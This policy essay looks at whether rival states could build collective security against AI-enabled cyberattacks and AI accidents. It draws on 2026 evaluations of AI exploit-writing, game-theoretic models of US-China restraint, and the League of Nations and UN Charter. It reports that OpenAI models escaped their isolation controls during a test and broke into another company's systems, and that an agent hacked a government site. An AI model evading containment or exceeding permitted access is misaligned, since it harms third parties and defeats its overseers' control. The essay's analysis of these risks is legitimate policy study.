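# Collective Security for AI Safety and AI-Enabled Cyber Risk: Requirements and Historical Precedents

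## What collective security means and how AI has changed cyber risk

Collective security is an arrangement, open to all states including rivals, in which every member must respond to a threat against any other, even when the threat comes from a fellow member. Immanuel Kant sketched a league of free states in 1795, and governments have twice tried to build something like it on a world scale, with the League of Nations after the First World War and the United Nations after the Second. Both bodies were designed with armies and borders in mind. In the spring of 2026, an AI model proved able to find and use flaws in every major operating system. Since then, the question has arisen whether states that distrust one another could still treat a cyberattack on one of them, or an accident with an advanced AI system, as a concern for all.

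### Who must respond under each arrangement

Suppose someone breaks into a small state's hospital network and scrambles the patient records, so that surgeons cancel operations and ambulances drive on to the next town. The state's security arrangements determine which governments have a duty to respond.

Without any arrangement, the small state must respond alone, which scholars call self-help. Its national cyber agency, if it has one, restores the records and looks for the culprit. Other governments may lend experts out of goodwill or self-interest, but they have no obligation to, and a small state can rarely do much to a strong attacker by itself.

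In collective defence, allies promise to help one another against attackers outside the group. NATO is the best-known case. Article 5 of its founding treaty counts an armed attack on one ally as an attack on all, though each ally chooses what help to give. The allies must assist the small state only if it belongs to NATO, the attacker is outside the alliance, and they judge that scrambling hospital records amounts to an armed attack. A neighbour outside NATO has no claim to this help, even if the same intruder attacks the same hospital software.

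Rivals also make limited agreements with each other. Two great powers might promise not to hack each other's hospitals, or set up a hotline for asking whether an intrusion was deliberate. They would owe these duties only to each other, so a small state would have no claim on either unless it had signed too. Even then, it would get only what the text promises, which seldom includes help when it is attacked.

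Under collective security, every member has to respond to an attack on any other member, even if it trades with the attacker, hosts its troops or usually votes with it. Among five states, an alliance might join A, B and C against Y and Z, whereas collective security joins all five in a single pact against whichever of them breaks it. People use the slogan "an attack on one is an attack on all" for both, which causes much confusion.

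"Indivisible security" differs from collective security in meaning and history, despite the similar name. The phrase dates from the Cold War, and the Helsinki Accords of 1975 applied it to Europe, meaning that no state's security can be separated from that of the others in its region. It does not oblige any state to defend another, so a government can endorse it without committing to collective security. Russia used the phrase in 2022 to justify the military build-up around Ukraine that ended in invasion, and China has made it part of its Global Security Initiative, a diplomatic programme that Xi Jinping proposed the same year.

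### What the classical idea takes for granted

Theorists of the mid-twentieth century set out what collective security needs in order to work. Hans Morgenthau named three prerequisites in 1948 and A. F. K. Organski five assumptions in 1960. The two lists overlap, and most of their content comes down to four premises:

- There is an aggressor, and the other members can identify it.
- The members share a judgement of the facts, so that they do not spend the crisis arguing over who did what.
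- Each member is willing to act against the aggressor even if the aggressor is its friend.
- The members together have enough power to prevail, and preferably so much that nobody tries.

Organski also assumed that all members are equally free and able to join in. That was doubtful for armies and is more doubtful for cyber operations, because many governments have few cyber specialists. Morgenthau held that the coalition had to be far stronger than its opponents and that its members had to put the common good above their own conflicting interests. Critics thought this unrealistic from the start. Frederick Schuman argued in 1945 that the future United Nations could keep the peace only while the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain acted together.

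In the hospital case, the premises of collective security already hold less well when the attacker is a state. The evidence consists of traces on computers, often in several countries, and a government that doesn't want to act against a friendly state can always call it insufficient. Joint power also matters less because superior force can't restore patient records.

### What AI models can now do to software

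A vulnerability is a software flaw that lets someone make a program do what its makers did not intend. It is called a zero-day vulnerability if the people who could fix it do not know about it. An exploit is the code or sequence of inputs that takes advantage of a vulnerability. A patch is the maker's fix, and it protects only the machines whose owners install it. An attacker needs both a vulnerability and an exploit. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) treats finding vulnerabilities and building exploits as separate skills because AI has not advanced equally in both.

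On 7 April 2026 the American company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model that was unusually good at computer security. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) reported in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* that the model could find and exploit zero-day vulnerabilities in every major operating system and web browser when a user directed it to. They put a program and its source code in a sealed environment, asked the model in a short paragraph to find a vulnerability, and let it read, run and test the program on its own. Many copies of the model worked in parallel, each on a different file, starting with the files the model had ranked as most likely to contain flaws. Another copy then checked whether each reported vulnerability was real and worth attention.

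The oldest flaw found was a 27-year-old bug in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Computers on the internet send data in numbered pieces, and the receiver reports which ranges have arrived. OpenBSD checked the end of each reported range but not its start. An attacker could make the arithmetic overflow by reporting a start about two billion places from the true position, so that the same number counted as both below one limit and above another. OpenBSD then deleted the only entry in a list, tried to attach a new entry to the deleted one, and crashed. Anyone who could connect to such a machine could crash it repeatedly. A thousand runs on OpenBSD cost under $20,000 and produced several dozen more findings.

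The ability to write exploits improved even more abruptly. Anthropic's previous model, Opus 4.6, turned a set of known Firefox flaws into working exploits twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview did so 181 times. Engineers at the company with no formal security training asked for an exploit in the evening and had a complete one by morning. According to Carlini and colleagues, this ability came from general progress in coding and reasoning, not from training specifically for it. This suggests that other developers will also build models that can write exploits, whether or not they intend to.

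Much of this rested at first on Anthropic's word, because over 99% of the flaws were still unpatched and the company withheld the details. Outside evidence comes from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which built a simulated company network in which an attacker must complete 32 steps to take full control, about 20 hours' work for a human expert. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the model completed all 32 steps in three of ten attempts, the first model to do so, and solved 73% of separate expert-level tasks. AISI found that a later version of Mythos Preview succeeded in six of ten attempts and also completed a second simulation that no earlier model had completed. Because the simulated networks had no active defenders and setting off an alarm carried no penalty, AISI concluded only that the model can attack small, weakly defended networks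 once it has access to them. Many hospitals probably have networks of this kind.

Sceptics have asked whether the leap was as large as Anthropic claimed. Epoch AI combined about fifteen tests, mostly of exploit building, and put Mythos Preview roughly seven months ahead of the earlier trend (uncertainty range three to thirteen months). It was less sure of a leap in finding flaws. Discoveries surged in April and May, but so did spending on the search, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws for the same money. The maintainers of curl, a heavily audited networking tool, received one minor vulnerability and four false alarms from the model. It is clearer that AI was already good at finding flaws before Mythos and that turning flaws into exploits has since become much easier.

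This matters for patches as well, because a patch reveals the flaw it fixes. An attacker can compare the old and new versions of a program, work out what was wrong, and attack anyone who has not yet updated. This work used to require scarce experts and often took weeks. In *Measuring LLMs’ impact on N-day exploits*, Xiao, Abbott and colleagues (2026) gave Mythos Preview 18 recent security patches for the part of Firefox that runs web code. It built eight working exploits without human help, the first in just under an hour, whereas the corrected browser reached users 18 days after the fix became public. Given 21 patches for the core of Windows and no source code, it built eight more at about $2,000 each. The experiment covers only one stage of a real attack, which also requires finding targets, delivering the exploit and avoiding detection. Xiao and colleagues note that medical devices and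 industrial equipment are among the slowest to update, because many of them run on fixed maintenance schedules or cannot go offline.

### How many flaws, and whose

By mid-November 2026, the bodies that number newly discovered security flaws had recorded more than 100,000 since January, over twice the total for all of 2025. *Deux fois plus de failles de sécurité recensées en 2026 qu’en 2025* (Loupia, 2026), an article on the French technology site Clubic, takes the figure from the security firm VulnCheck, which believes that researchers found most of the flaws with the help of AI. The share that attackers exploit has stayed near 1.4%. Abdullahi (2026), in *2026 CVEs Pass 100,000*, argues that defenders should decide what to patch first based on evidence of exploitation and their own exposure, because severity scores alone are a poor guide. According to VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H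 2026* (2026), 14 of 1,061 flaws found by AI were exploited, or 1.3%, so these flaws do not seem more dangerous than the rest.

The share of flaws that were exploited held steady while the total doubled, so the number exploited grew. At the November count, 1.4% is about 1,400 flaws, and that figure may rise because attackers often take months to exploit a flaw. VulnCheck put the median delay between publication and known exploitation at 80 days in the first half of 2026, down from 120 in 2025. *Google* (Greig, 2026), an article on the findings of that company's threat analysts, reports 141 exploited flaws in the first eight months of the year, compared with 127 in all of the previous year. Google counts far fewer cases than VulnCheck but also found an increase. However, the number of flaws attacked within a month of publication held steady at roughly 200. Up to the autumn, exploitation had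 grown and sped up, but much less than discovery had.

Weak security in one country concerns other governments because countries share software. A hospital in a small state uses the same operating systems and browsers as hospitals, banks and ministries everywhere, so an exploit that works on one will work, perhaps after small changes, on the others. The standard example is WannaCry, a self-spreading program that disrupted hospitals across England in 2017. Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (2026) describes the damage as accidental and reports that the program hit over 200,000 computer systems around the world before a young researcher found a way to switch it off. Microsoft had issued a patch 59 days before the attack, but the affected hospitals had not applied it. Today an attacker would need far less time than that to exploit such a flaw.

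When countries use the same software, one government's private decisions also affect the others. If its intelligence service finds a flaw and reports it, everyone becomes safer, including rivals. If the service keeps the flaw secret for its own operations, its own country's hospitals stay exposed, along with everyone else's, to whoever finds the flaw next. Inexpensive AI search probably shortens the time until that happens, which makes secrecy harder to justify than it used to be. This is the best practical argument for bringing rivals into a common arrangement. It shows that states have an interest in one another's defences, but not whether they would accept a duty to act on that interest.

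### States, criminals and AI systems acting outside their instructions

A state whose intelligence service breaks into a hospital's network fits the classical theorists' idea of an aggressor. State-sponsored intrusions remain common, though their volume is hard to judge. VulnCheck (2026) linked 13% fewer new vulnerabilities to named state-sponsored groups in 2025 than in the year before, while Chinese-linked exploitation rose and Iranian-linked activity fell. These figures cover only cases where someone could name the group, so they depend on how well investigators identify attackers as well as on what states do.

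Criminals mostly want money. Ransomware is software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays, and hospitals are attractive targets because they cannot go long without their files. VulnCheck found that 56.4% of the flaws used in 2025 ransomware attacks first came to light because attackers were already using them, so prompt patching would not have stopped the earliest attacks. AI lets more people carry out such attacks. Goldstein's *Six Reasons Claude Mythos Is an Inflection Point for AI* quotes the AI researcher Dan Hendrycks, whose main worry is that such models make it "much easier for non-state actors to take down critical infrastructure". The intelligence agencies of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand gave a similar warning in a joint statement in June 2026. They said that AI lowers the barriers for attackers and that assumptions about cyber risk can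 now go out of date in months, according to The Straits Times' *AI cybersecurity risks* (2026).

Criminal gangs can't join a collective security agreement between states, but members can demand that the government where a gang operates arrest it. Collective security can therefore extend to gangs if members accept a duty to police their own territory. This is harder when a government backs the gang. Weeks after WannaCry, a second and more destructive program spread through companies and governments. Chatham House attributes it to a "Russia-backed cybercriminal group", which leaves much room for dispute about whom to hold responsible.

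A separate risk is that an AI system acts outside its instructions. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that in July 2026, several of the company's models got around the controls isolating them during a security test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. The Information's *OpenAI Agent Hacked Australian Government, Prime Minister Says* reports that an OpenAI agent had also hacked a website of Australia's Department of Health in June 2026 and reached non-public data.

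If a system like the one in the July test got into the small state's hospital network, the first premise of collective security would fail, because no government would have ordered the intrusion and perhaps no person would have wanted it. The developer may have been careless and its home state may have supervised it badly, but carelessness is not aggression. A threat of joint punishment cannot deter an act that nobody decided on. At most, it can make developers and their governments more careful beforehand. The other premises would also be harder to satisfy. Members could agree on the facts only if the company opened its records. Acting against a friend would mean putting pressure on the state where the company has its offices. Chatham House expects the next big advance in cyber capability to come from the United States or China, and no coalition of the remaining members could easily coerce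 either.

An accident is in one respect easier to handle than an attack, because a government that intended no harm has less reason to defend what happened, although it may still want to protect a valuable company or hide an embarrassing lapse. The most urgent steps are to stop the system, warn others who run the same software and hand over the system's records, none of which requires defeating anyone. States already do something similar after a reactor accident or at the start of an epidemic. But on the first morning, the small state's staff know only that its own records are unreadable, so it cannot yet choose between the two kinds of response. An exploit leaves much the same traces whether a spy, a thief or a runaway program used it.

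## Choosing between national defence, a bloc and a universal arrangement

Joint investigations, shared warnings and help from foreign experts take months or years to set up. A government therefore has to decide before a cyberattack whether to rely on its own agencies, join a group of aligned states, or seek an arrangement that includes rivals. Most governments do some of each, but one choice can undermine another. A bloc that withholds technology from a rival gives that rival less reason to cooperate, and a state that shares sensitive knowledge with rivals may lose its allies' trust.

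### What a state can do alone

Most of the useful work in cyber defence happens at home, which is the best argument for national defence. In June 2026 the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, jointly warned about AI. The *Five Eyes Cyber Security Agencies Statement* (2026), which the American National Security Agency (NSA) released, lists five practical steps: connect fewer systems to the outside, install patches faster, deal with old, unsupported systems, control more strictly who can log in, and rehearse for a breach. A hospital can take all five without a treaty. The English hospitals that WannaCry hit in 2017 needed no foreign help to install the patch they had neglected. A government acting alone also keeps its secrets and doesn't depend on a partner that may change its mind.

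For the country that leads in AI, self-reliance can become a policy of staying ahead. *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security* (Ferguson, 2026) quotes the phrase "national strategy to achieve global AI dominance" from a White House framework of March 2026. That May, President Trump postponed an order on voluntary testing of new models, citing the American lead and saying, "I don't want to do anything that's going to get in the way". He signed a weaker version in June. A lead does help defenders at first, since the country whose company builds a model like Claude Mythos Preview can search its own software for flaws before anyone else does. According to Anthropic's *2028* (2026), the makers of Firefox used the model to fix more security bugs in one month than in all of 2025.

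*The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) presents opposing views on whether a faster race would make the world safer. Sarah Kreps argues that the period before artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people, is dangerous because rivals have to guess each other's progress. She argues that a quick, open race would shorten that period. Miles Brundage answers that racing already leads companies to cut corners on safety and that the consequences will grow with the models' abilities. The escape of OpenAI's models during a test in July 2026 fits Brundage's worry, though it doesn't prove that haste was the cause. Kreps's argument also depends on the race being open, and a country racing for an advantage has good reason to hide its progress.

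The small state with the scrambled hospital records has no lead to exploit. Its agency can't repair software that a foreign company maintains or seize a server in another country, and it learns about new flaws mostly from others. Even if it follows all the advice in the Five Eyes statement, it may still need someone abroad to respond when it asks for help.

### Protection inside a bloc

Zelikow, Cuéllar and colleagues (2024) make the fullest case for a bloc in *Defense Against the AI Dark Arts*, a report for the Hoover Institution, an American policy institute. They want governments to find out what the worst people in the world could do with the most advanced models, including models that a hostile state trains for its own purposes on data no company has. Evaluators can learn this only by building some of the dangerous abilities themselves, much as vaccine researchers work with dangerous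 pathogens. No government would do this in front of a rival, but no country could do it well alone, because the engineers, chip factories and data centres are spread across many friendly states. Zelikow and colleagues conclude that the core group should be a small set of countries that are "ready, willing, and able".

Their plan adds wider groups around this core. The United States and Britain, whose AI safety institutes had already tested models together, would start the defence coalition and then add members. A larger group would bring together the countries that supply the hardware, and China would be welcome to join if it set up its own safety institute. The widest group would share scientific findings with everyone, as the international AI safety panel chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio already did with thirty countries, including China. The Hoover plan therefore combines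 a bloc for the secret work with a more open arrangement for the rest. Zelikow and colleagues doubt that universal controls can do more than this, because they find the record of such controls in biology, health and chemical weapons discouraging. Since they wrote, the US institute has lost some standing. Ferguson reports that the government renamed it and that its budget is only $10 million.

Anthropic goes further and wants the United States and its allies to hold a lead of 12 to 24 months over China, by tightening controls on chip exports and stopping Chinese firms from copying American models. Its best argument is that a close race would make AI less safe, because companies would feel pressed to release models before testing them properly and governments would hesitate to slow them down. Anthropic adds that only 3 of 13 leading Chinese laboratories had published any safety evaluation results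 as of 2025. The company has a commercial interest in rules that hold back its competitors, and ChinAI's *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition* accuses it of stating opinions with more confidence than the facts support. Neither point refutes the argument about a close race, which applies to any two sides.

The existing bloc is much looser than either plan. The officials who signed the Five Eyes statement call their sharing of threat information "critical to our collective security", but they use the phrase loosely, since the statement is addressed to business leaders and obliges none of the five governments to help another or an outsider. In Muncaster (2026), *Five Eyes Group Issues Urgent Call to Tackle Frontier AI Threats*, a manager at the security firm Check Point responds by calling for a global coalition, arguing that the threat exceeds any one country's means. Zelikow and colleagues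 had already warned against reflexively extending their coalition to the Five Eyes, since that partnership grew out of signals intelligence in the Second World War. They name Japan, Taiwan, South Korea, the Netherlands, Israel and the United States as the places that dominate the supply of AI hardware outside China, and of these only the United States belongs to the Five Eyes.

Wherever a bloc draws its boundary, it will offend a partner. The Biden administration proposed ranking countries in tiers for access to advanced chips, and it left India, Israel and Poland out of the top tier even though Washington counts all three as major partners. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) recommended that Washington keep the tiers but treat these three countries better.

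A more serious weakness appeared in June 2026, when the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for every foreign national inside or outside the country. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that an American official confirmed the order, which cited national security. According to the German broadcaster DW, it covered even Anthropic's own foreign employees, and the company shut off access for all customers to be sure of complying. The order did not distinguish allies from rivals. Any ally that had planned its defences around these models lost them overnight, even though it had broken no commitment, and it had no guarantee of access to invoke.

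### The position of middle powers

Ten days before Bloomberg's report, Chatham House had warned that close ties with a superpower do not guarantee middle powers access to the best models in a crisis. Middle powers are countries with some technical capacity and diplomatic influence but no frontier AI company. At the time, Anthropic had given Mythos Preview to 12 named partners, mostly American technology firms and banks, and to more than 40 other organisations. Britain's AI Security Institute also had access, and Anthropic had recently offered it to the European Union after talks, but most other governments and central banks had none.

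Chatham House sees two options for middle powers. They can align with the United States or China, offering public data, energy or preferential treatment in exchange for access to models and help building data centres. This may suit countries that want the investment, but Chatham House thinks more AI infrastructure does little for cyber defence. Or they can coordinate with one another. They already have a loose network for exchanging information about AI risks, which includes the European Union, Britain, Japan and Kenya, and they could expand it to send response teams across borders. As a group they could also bargain with AI companies, which want reliable customers and don't want the systems they depend on to collapse.

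Coordination of this kind would give the small state more help than it has now, but not a frontier model or influence over the two governments that oversee nearly all such models. Middle powers' most distinctive contribution is probably a meeting place. Chatham House suggests Switzerland, Singapore and Britain as hosts for discreet contacts if official talks between Washington and Beijing stall during an emergency. Members of such a group could also draft rules that a rival might later accept, because Beijing would be less suspicious of a text from Singapore or Nairobi than of one from Washington.

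### Bringing rivals in

The argument for including rivals is that they run the same flawed software, and neither Washington nor Beijing wants a criminal gang to have a model that can exploit it. Most of its advocates propose a pact between the United States and China and leave other states for later. Ferguson wants the two countries to use their joint dominance of advanced AI to stop models of the Mythos class from spreading, as the nuclear powers tried to do with nuclear weapons in the 1960s. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, propose a "cartel" of leading states and companies that would agree on ways to tell military AI from civilian AI. Both proposals limit membership to the powerful, and either arrangement would become part of collective security only if its members also took on obligations to small states.

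Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, make the strongest claim for such a pact: that restraint by both sides is the rational choice for each of them. The sequel, Martin and Kelly's *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* (2026), holds that outsiders can audit limits on how companies develop frontier models. The governments themselves have got as far as talking. They agreed at a summit in May 2026 to reopen a dialogue on AI safety that had lapsed in 2024, and AI was on the agenda again for Xi Jinping's visit to the White House in September, as Lonergan (2026) notes in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*

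### When restraint is rational

Whether restraint is rational depends on what each side could gain by breaking it. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) model this choice mathematically in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a report for the research organisation RAND. Two countries choose once, at the same time, between a baseline pace of development and an accelerated pace that neglects safety. One of them is certain to build AGI first and receives a payoff *A*, while the other receives *B* from adopting the technology later. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the slower country's chance drops to *x*, which is less than one half. If either accelerates, both lose *c*, which represents disasters such as loss of control over AI, new weapons in the wrong hands or a war between great powers.

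Suppose the other country keeps to the baseline. By accelerating, a country raises its chance of being first from 0.5 to 1 − *x*. Its expected gain is therefore (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*), and the price is *c*. The outcome depends on which is larger:

- If the gain is larger than *c*, each country does better by accelerating whatever the other does, and both end up worse off than if neither had. This is the prisoner's dilemma of the title.
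- If *c* is larger, mutual restraint is stable, because neither country wants to break it alone. But mutual racing is stable as well. Once the other side has accelerated, both will pay *c* in any case, and holding back only lowers one's own chance of winning. Game theorists call this a coordination game.

The second case is more instructive for diplomats because it shows that two governments can agree that the race is too dangerous to be worth winning and still race, because each expects the other to. In this model, Martin and Kelly must believe that the danger outweighs the prize, and even then restraint is rational only for a state that is confident enough of the other's restraint.

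Abraham and colleagues also let the countries choose again in every round until AGI arrives, collecting smaller returns from ordinary progress in the meantime. If AGI is unlikely to arrive in any given round, those returns matter most, and the countries can sustain cooperation as long as mutual restraint gives them higher returns per round than mutual racing. As AGI's likely arrival gets closer, the final prize matters more. If that prize outweighs the danger, an agreement becomes harder to keep just as the technology becomes powerful.

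The model makes several acknowledged simplifications. It assumes that both countries are equally strong, have the same information and judge the risks alike, and that their governments direct the companies. It also omits criminals and small states. A simpler repeated game suits cyber defence better because, unlike the race to AGI, cyber defence has no end point. A country that wins this month's contest over hospital software faces another next month.

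### How much confidence, and how quickly cheating must come to light

Two rival states that use the same software can each cooperate, by reporting the flaws they find and not attacking the other's hospitals, or defect, by keeping the flaws for their own operations. The table shows the payoff to one state. The numbers are invented because nobody has measured the real ones, but the reasoning also applies to other numbers.

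| | The other cooperates | The other defects |
|---|---|---|
| This state cooperates | 4 | 0 |
| This state defects | 3 or 5 | 2 |

If the payoff for defecting alone is 3 and the other state cooperates with probability *q*, cooperating yields 4*q* on average, while defecting yields 3*q* + 2(1 − *q*), or 2 + *q*. Cooperating is therefore at least as good as defecting when *q* is two-thirds or more. A government that thinks its rival is 70% likely to keep the bargain should keep it too, but at 60% it should not.

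Now suppose a state that defects alone gets 5. The average return from defecting becomes 5*q* + 2(1 − *q*), or 2 + 3*q*, which is more than the 4*q* from cooperating for every possible value of *q*. In a single round, even a state that is certain the other will cooperate does better by defecting, because it gets 5 instead of 4.

This suggests that lowering the reward for cheating can matter more than building trust. Cheap AI search may already be lowering that reward by shortening the useful life of a secret flaw. Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, argues that a pact could work without trust, through shared warning signs and enforceable brakes. In the example, brakes would lower the 5 towards 3, and warning signs would help each side judge whether *q* is above two-thirds. Each side would still need some confidence in the other's conduct, but that confidence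 can come from evidence instead of goodwill.

Repeated play can also sustain cooperation when cheating yields 5. Suppose that discovered cheating ends cooperation for good, leaving both sides with 2 in every later round. A state values future payoffs using a discount factor *d*, so at *d* = 0.9 a payoff in the next round is worth 90% of the same payoff now. Cooperating for ever yields 4 in each round, which is worth 4/(1 − *d*) in total. A state that cheats undetected for *k* rounds gets 5 in each of them and 2 in each round afterwards, which is worth (5 − 3*d*^*k*)/(1 − *d*). Cooperating is therefore at least as good as cheating when *d*^*k* is one-third or more.

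With a factor of 0.9, cheating becomes worthwhile only if it stays hidden for more than 10 rounds, since 0.9 to the tenth power is about 0.35 and to the eleventh about 0.31. With a factor of 0.7, the limit is 3 rounds. If a round is a month, the agreement holds for the more patient government even if inspectors take ten months to catch a cheat, but fails for the less patient one if they take four. A government may be impatient by temperament, or because it expects to lose office or expects a breakthrough to end the contest soon. If negotiators can't speed up monitoring, they would have to make cheating less rewarding.

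The example is optimistic in assuming that no innocent state is blamed. A criminal's break-in can look like a rival's, so a rule that permanently ends cooperation after one offence would eventually end it by mistake. Oddly, the victim also keeps cooperating while it receives nothing, which makes sense only if it can't tell what is causing its losses. That is often true of espionage, but less often of attacks that scramble hospital records.

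### Would the leader join, and would China bargain?

Assuming equal players simplifies the mathematics, but the United States and China are not equal in AI. A leader that expects a lasting advantage may see nothing to gain from an agreement. In the RAND model, such a country has *A* far above *B* and can make its rival's chance very small by accelerating. Anthropic's wish to lock in a lead of up to two years is close to this position, although the company favours safety talks with Chinese experts and thinks they go best when America is well ahead.

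One reply is that a leading country's AI capabilities leak to its rivals. In May 2026, Anthropic itself said only that the American lead was "at least several months". In September, the NSA (2026) and two other American agencies warned that Chinese companies were running industrial-scale campaigns of distillation, which means training a model on a stronger one's answers. Anthropic draws the opposite conclusion from the same leak and wants it stopped. That could work, but the leak had not been stopped by the time of the agencies' warning, four months after the company's appeal.

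Even a lasting lead in AI might protect a country less than it hopes. James Fearon, another contributor to the collection by Kreps and colleagues, argues that AGI won't free any country from the threat of nuclear retaliation, because a state could never test a disarming first strike in advance and its opponent could respond with decoys and other delivery systems. Fearon worries more about small groups that use AI to make biological or chemical weapons, a danger that remains however far America is ahead of China. Hospitals would also remain exposed to cyberattacks, because defenders have to find every flaw while an attacker needs only one that is unpatched.

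A large lead can also frighten the other side into acting first. Karl Mueller points out in the same collection that leaders act on what they believe, so a rival might attack to prevent a decisive breakthrough that would never have happened. Ferguson fears that China might try to seize Taiwan's chip factories for this reason. None of this will persuade a government that is sure of its lead and comfortable with the risk, but it does suggest that such confidence could be dangerous.

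The opposite objection is that China won't bargain until it has caught up. China Books Review's *Before parity*, written in the weeks after Anthropic announced Mythos, draws on nuclear history to predict that there will be no credible conversation on control until Beijing has comparable capabilities. Townhall's *Trump Has the Cards for an AI Deal With China* describes a meeting in Beijing where the American visitor brought up nuclear coordination between Washington and Moscow, and a Chinese counterpart replied, "That did not end well for the Soviet Union." Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, agrees that China won't accept a deal that fixes it in second place, and proposes that Washington threaten to throttle China to obtain a deal that binds both countries.

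Ferguson argues that although the Soviet Union put off limits on its arsenal until it had caught up, China should negotiate now because it is behind and has reason to fear an American attack. This better explains why a deal would be good for China than why China would trust one. Being behind also gives China a motive to catch up faster, or to make the kind of move on Taiwan that Ferguson dreads. The nuclear record gives firmer support to a narrower reply to the parity argument, that parity came before the treaties that capped arsenals but not before every agreement. In 1963, when the Soviet Union had far fewer warheads than the United States, it agreed to a hotline with Washington and a ban on most nuclear tests.

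Both objections concern agreements that affect who is ahead. A pause that freezes the gap suits the leader, while the follower would gain more from a deal that lets both sides arrive together. Anthropic's preference for negotiating from a large lead belongs with the first kind. An essay on Lawfare, an American site on law and national security, defends the second kind, arguing that a truce makes more sense the closer the race is, since it would preserve the present balance of power. The RAND model can't settle this disagreement because it doesn't include a leader. But neither objection has much force against a promise not to attack hospitals, or to warn others about a runaway model, because such a promise hardly changes anyone's place in the race.

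*Before parity* proposes that the US and Chinese governments rule out attacks on civilian infrastructure, keep the most dangerous AI capabilities away from non-state groups, and allow time for patching whenever a new model crosses an agreed threshold. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* would start with a smaller step, regular exchanges between government experts that require no concessions from either side. It would add limits on releasing models only after some trust had returned.

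### Conditions that favour each choice

National defence should come first for money and staff where a country can fix the problem itself, as with patching, backups and old equipment. It can be the main strategy only for the few states that have enough specialists and either their own frontier models or at least dependable access to someone else's. For other states, it becomes more attractive when their partners prove unreliable, as the Americans did in June.

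A bloc is the better choice for defence against a rival and for work that would be dangerous to show that rival, such as testing what a model can do as a weapon. It needs members who trust one another with secrets and a leading power that makes a binding promise to keep supplying the others. Without such a promise, a middle power has good reason to pool its efforts with other middle powers before committing to either superpower.

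An arrangement that includes rivals makes most sense for threats that nobody can contain within national borders, such as self-spreading programs, criminal gangs with strong models, and AI systems acting outside their instructions. It requires the United States and China to take part, on terms that leave their relative positions roughly unchanged. Cheating also has to be detected before the cheater benefits from it. A small state would gain most from this arrangement but has the least power to bring it about.

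## Binding members to act: the League of Nations and the United Nations

A small state whose hospitals are under attack needs other governments to keep their promise to help, even when that requires sacrifice. Governments have twice written such a promise into a treaty meant for the whole world. The Covenant of the League of Nations, in force from January 1920, required every member to punish an aggressor at once, but let each member decide for itself whether aggression had occurred. Under the Charter of the United Nations, the Security Council decides for all members, and any of its five permanent members can veto a decision.

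### What the Covenant required

Article 10 of the League of Nations Covenant committed members to "respect and preserve" one another's territory and independence against outside aggression, but attached no penalty. The League's Council, made up of the great powers and a few elected members, would only "advise" members on how to do this. Article 11, which also attached no penalty, made any war or threat of war a concern of the whole League, even if it touched no member directly, and let any member demand an emergency meeting.

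Article 16 of the League Covenant set the penalty for members that broke their promise to try arbitration or an inquiry before going to war. Such a member counted as having attacked all the others, and they had to cut off its trade, finance and personal contacts immediately. Armed force was less certain, because the Council could only recommend what forces each member should send. Members also agreed to share the losses that sanctions caused them.

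The League's Covenant had large gaps. Article 5 required unanimity for most decisions. If the Council members who were not parties to a dispute couldn't agree unanimously on a report about it, Article 15 left League members free to take whatever action they thought necessary, including war. A League-era report reprinted in *Defining International Aggression* called the guarantees "indefinite in their principle and uncertain in their application".

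The members soon loosened the automatic duty to act as well. *Economic Sanctions* (1935), an article in New Zealand's Evening Post, reprints the guidelines that the Assembly, where every member had a vote, adopted in October 1921. Each member was to decide for itself whether anyone had broken the Covenant, so the duty was automatic only for a government that had already decided it applied. The Council would propose a starting date and a plan for sanctions, and could let particular states delay. The annotated text in the U.S. State Department's *The Covenant of the League of Nations (Art. 1 to 26)* includes an amendment under which the Council would have given an opinion on whether a breach had occurred, without counting the votes of the accused or the victim, but too few members ratified it.

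### What the Charter changed

Article 2(4) of the United Nations Charter forbids the threat or use of force against any state's territory or independence, whether or not anyone calls it war. Under Article 39, the Security Council determines whether there is a threat to the peace, a breach of the peace or an act of aggression. It can call for provisional measures (Article 40), order sanctions (Article 41) or use armed force (Article 42). The 1945 text already allowed sanctions to include cutting off a country's telegraph, radio and "other means of communication". Members must carry out the Council's decisions, though the Council may require only some of them to act.

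The UN Charter's drafters meant the Security Council to have troops. Article 43 committed members to provide forces under special agreements, which they were to negotiate "as soon as possible", but no state has ever concluded one. The Council can order every member to stop trading with an aggressor, but without these agreements it has to rely on members to volunteer troops.

The veto comes from Article 27(3). A substantive decision needs nine of the Council's fifteen votes, including those of the five permanent members: China, France, Russia, Britain and the United States. In practice, a permanent member's abstention does not block a decision. A party to a dispute must abstain from votes on peaceful settlement, but not from votes on sanctions or force. A permanent member accused of aggression can therefore vote on such measures against itself. The founders accepted this because they preferred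 deadlock to a Council order that might start a war between great powers.

Under Article 51, a state under armed attack may defend itself, and other states may help it, until the Council has taken the necessary measures, and they must report what they do (United Nations). If the Council is deadlocked, the victim must again rely on self-help and alliances, but its defenders are acting lawfully.

### Manchuria and Abyssinia

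In September 1931, Japanese officers blew up a stretch of railway in Manchuria, blamed the Chinese and began to occupy the region. China appealed to the League under Article 11, which allowed Japan to vote on the dispute. In October the Council voted 13 to 1 for a resolution calling on Japan to withdraw, but Japan's vote alone defeated it. The League then sent a commission of inquiry under the Earl of Lytton. By the time it reached Manchuria in April 1932, Japan had set up a new state there, Manchukuo.

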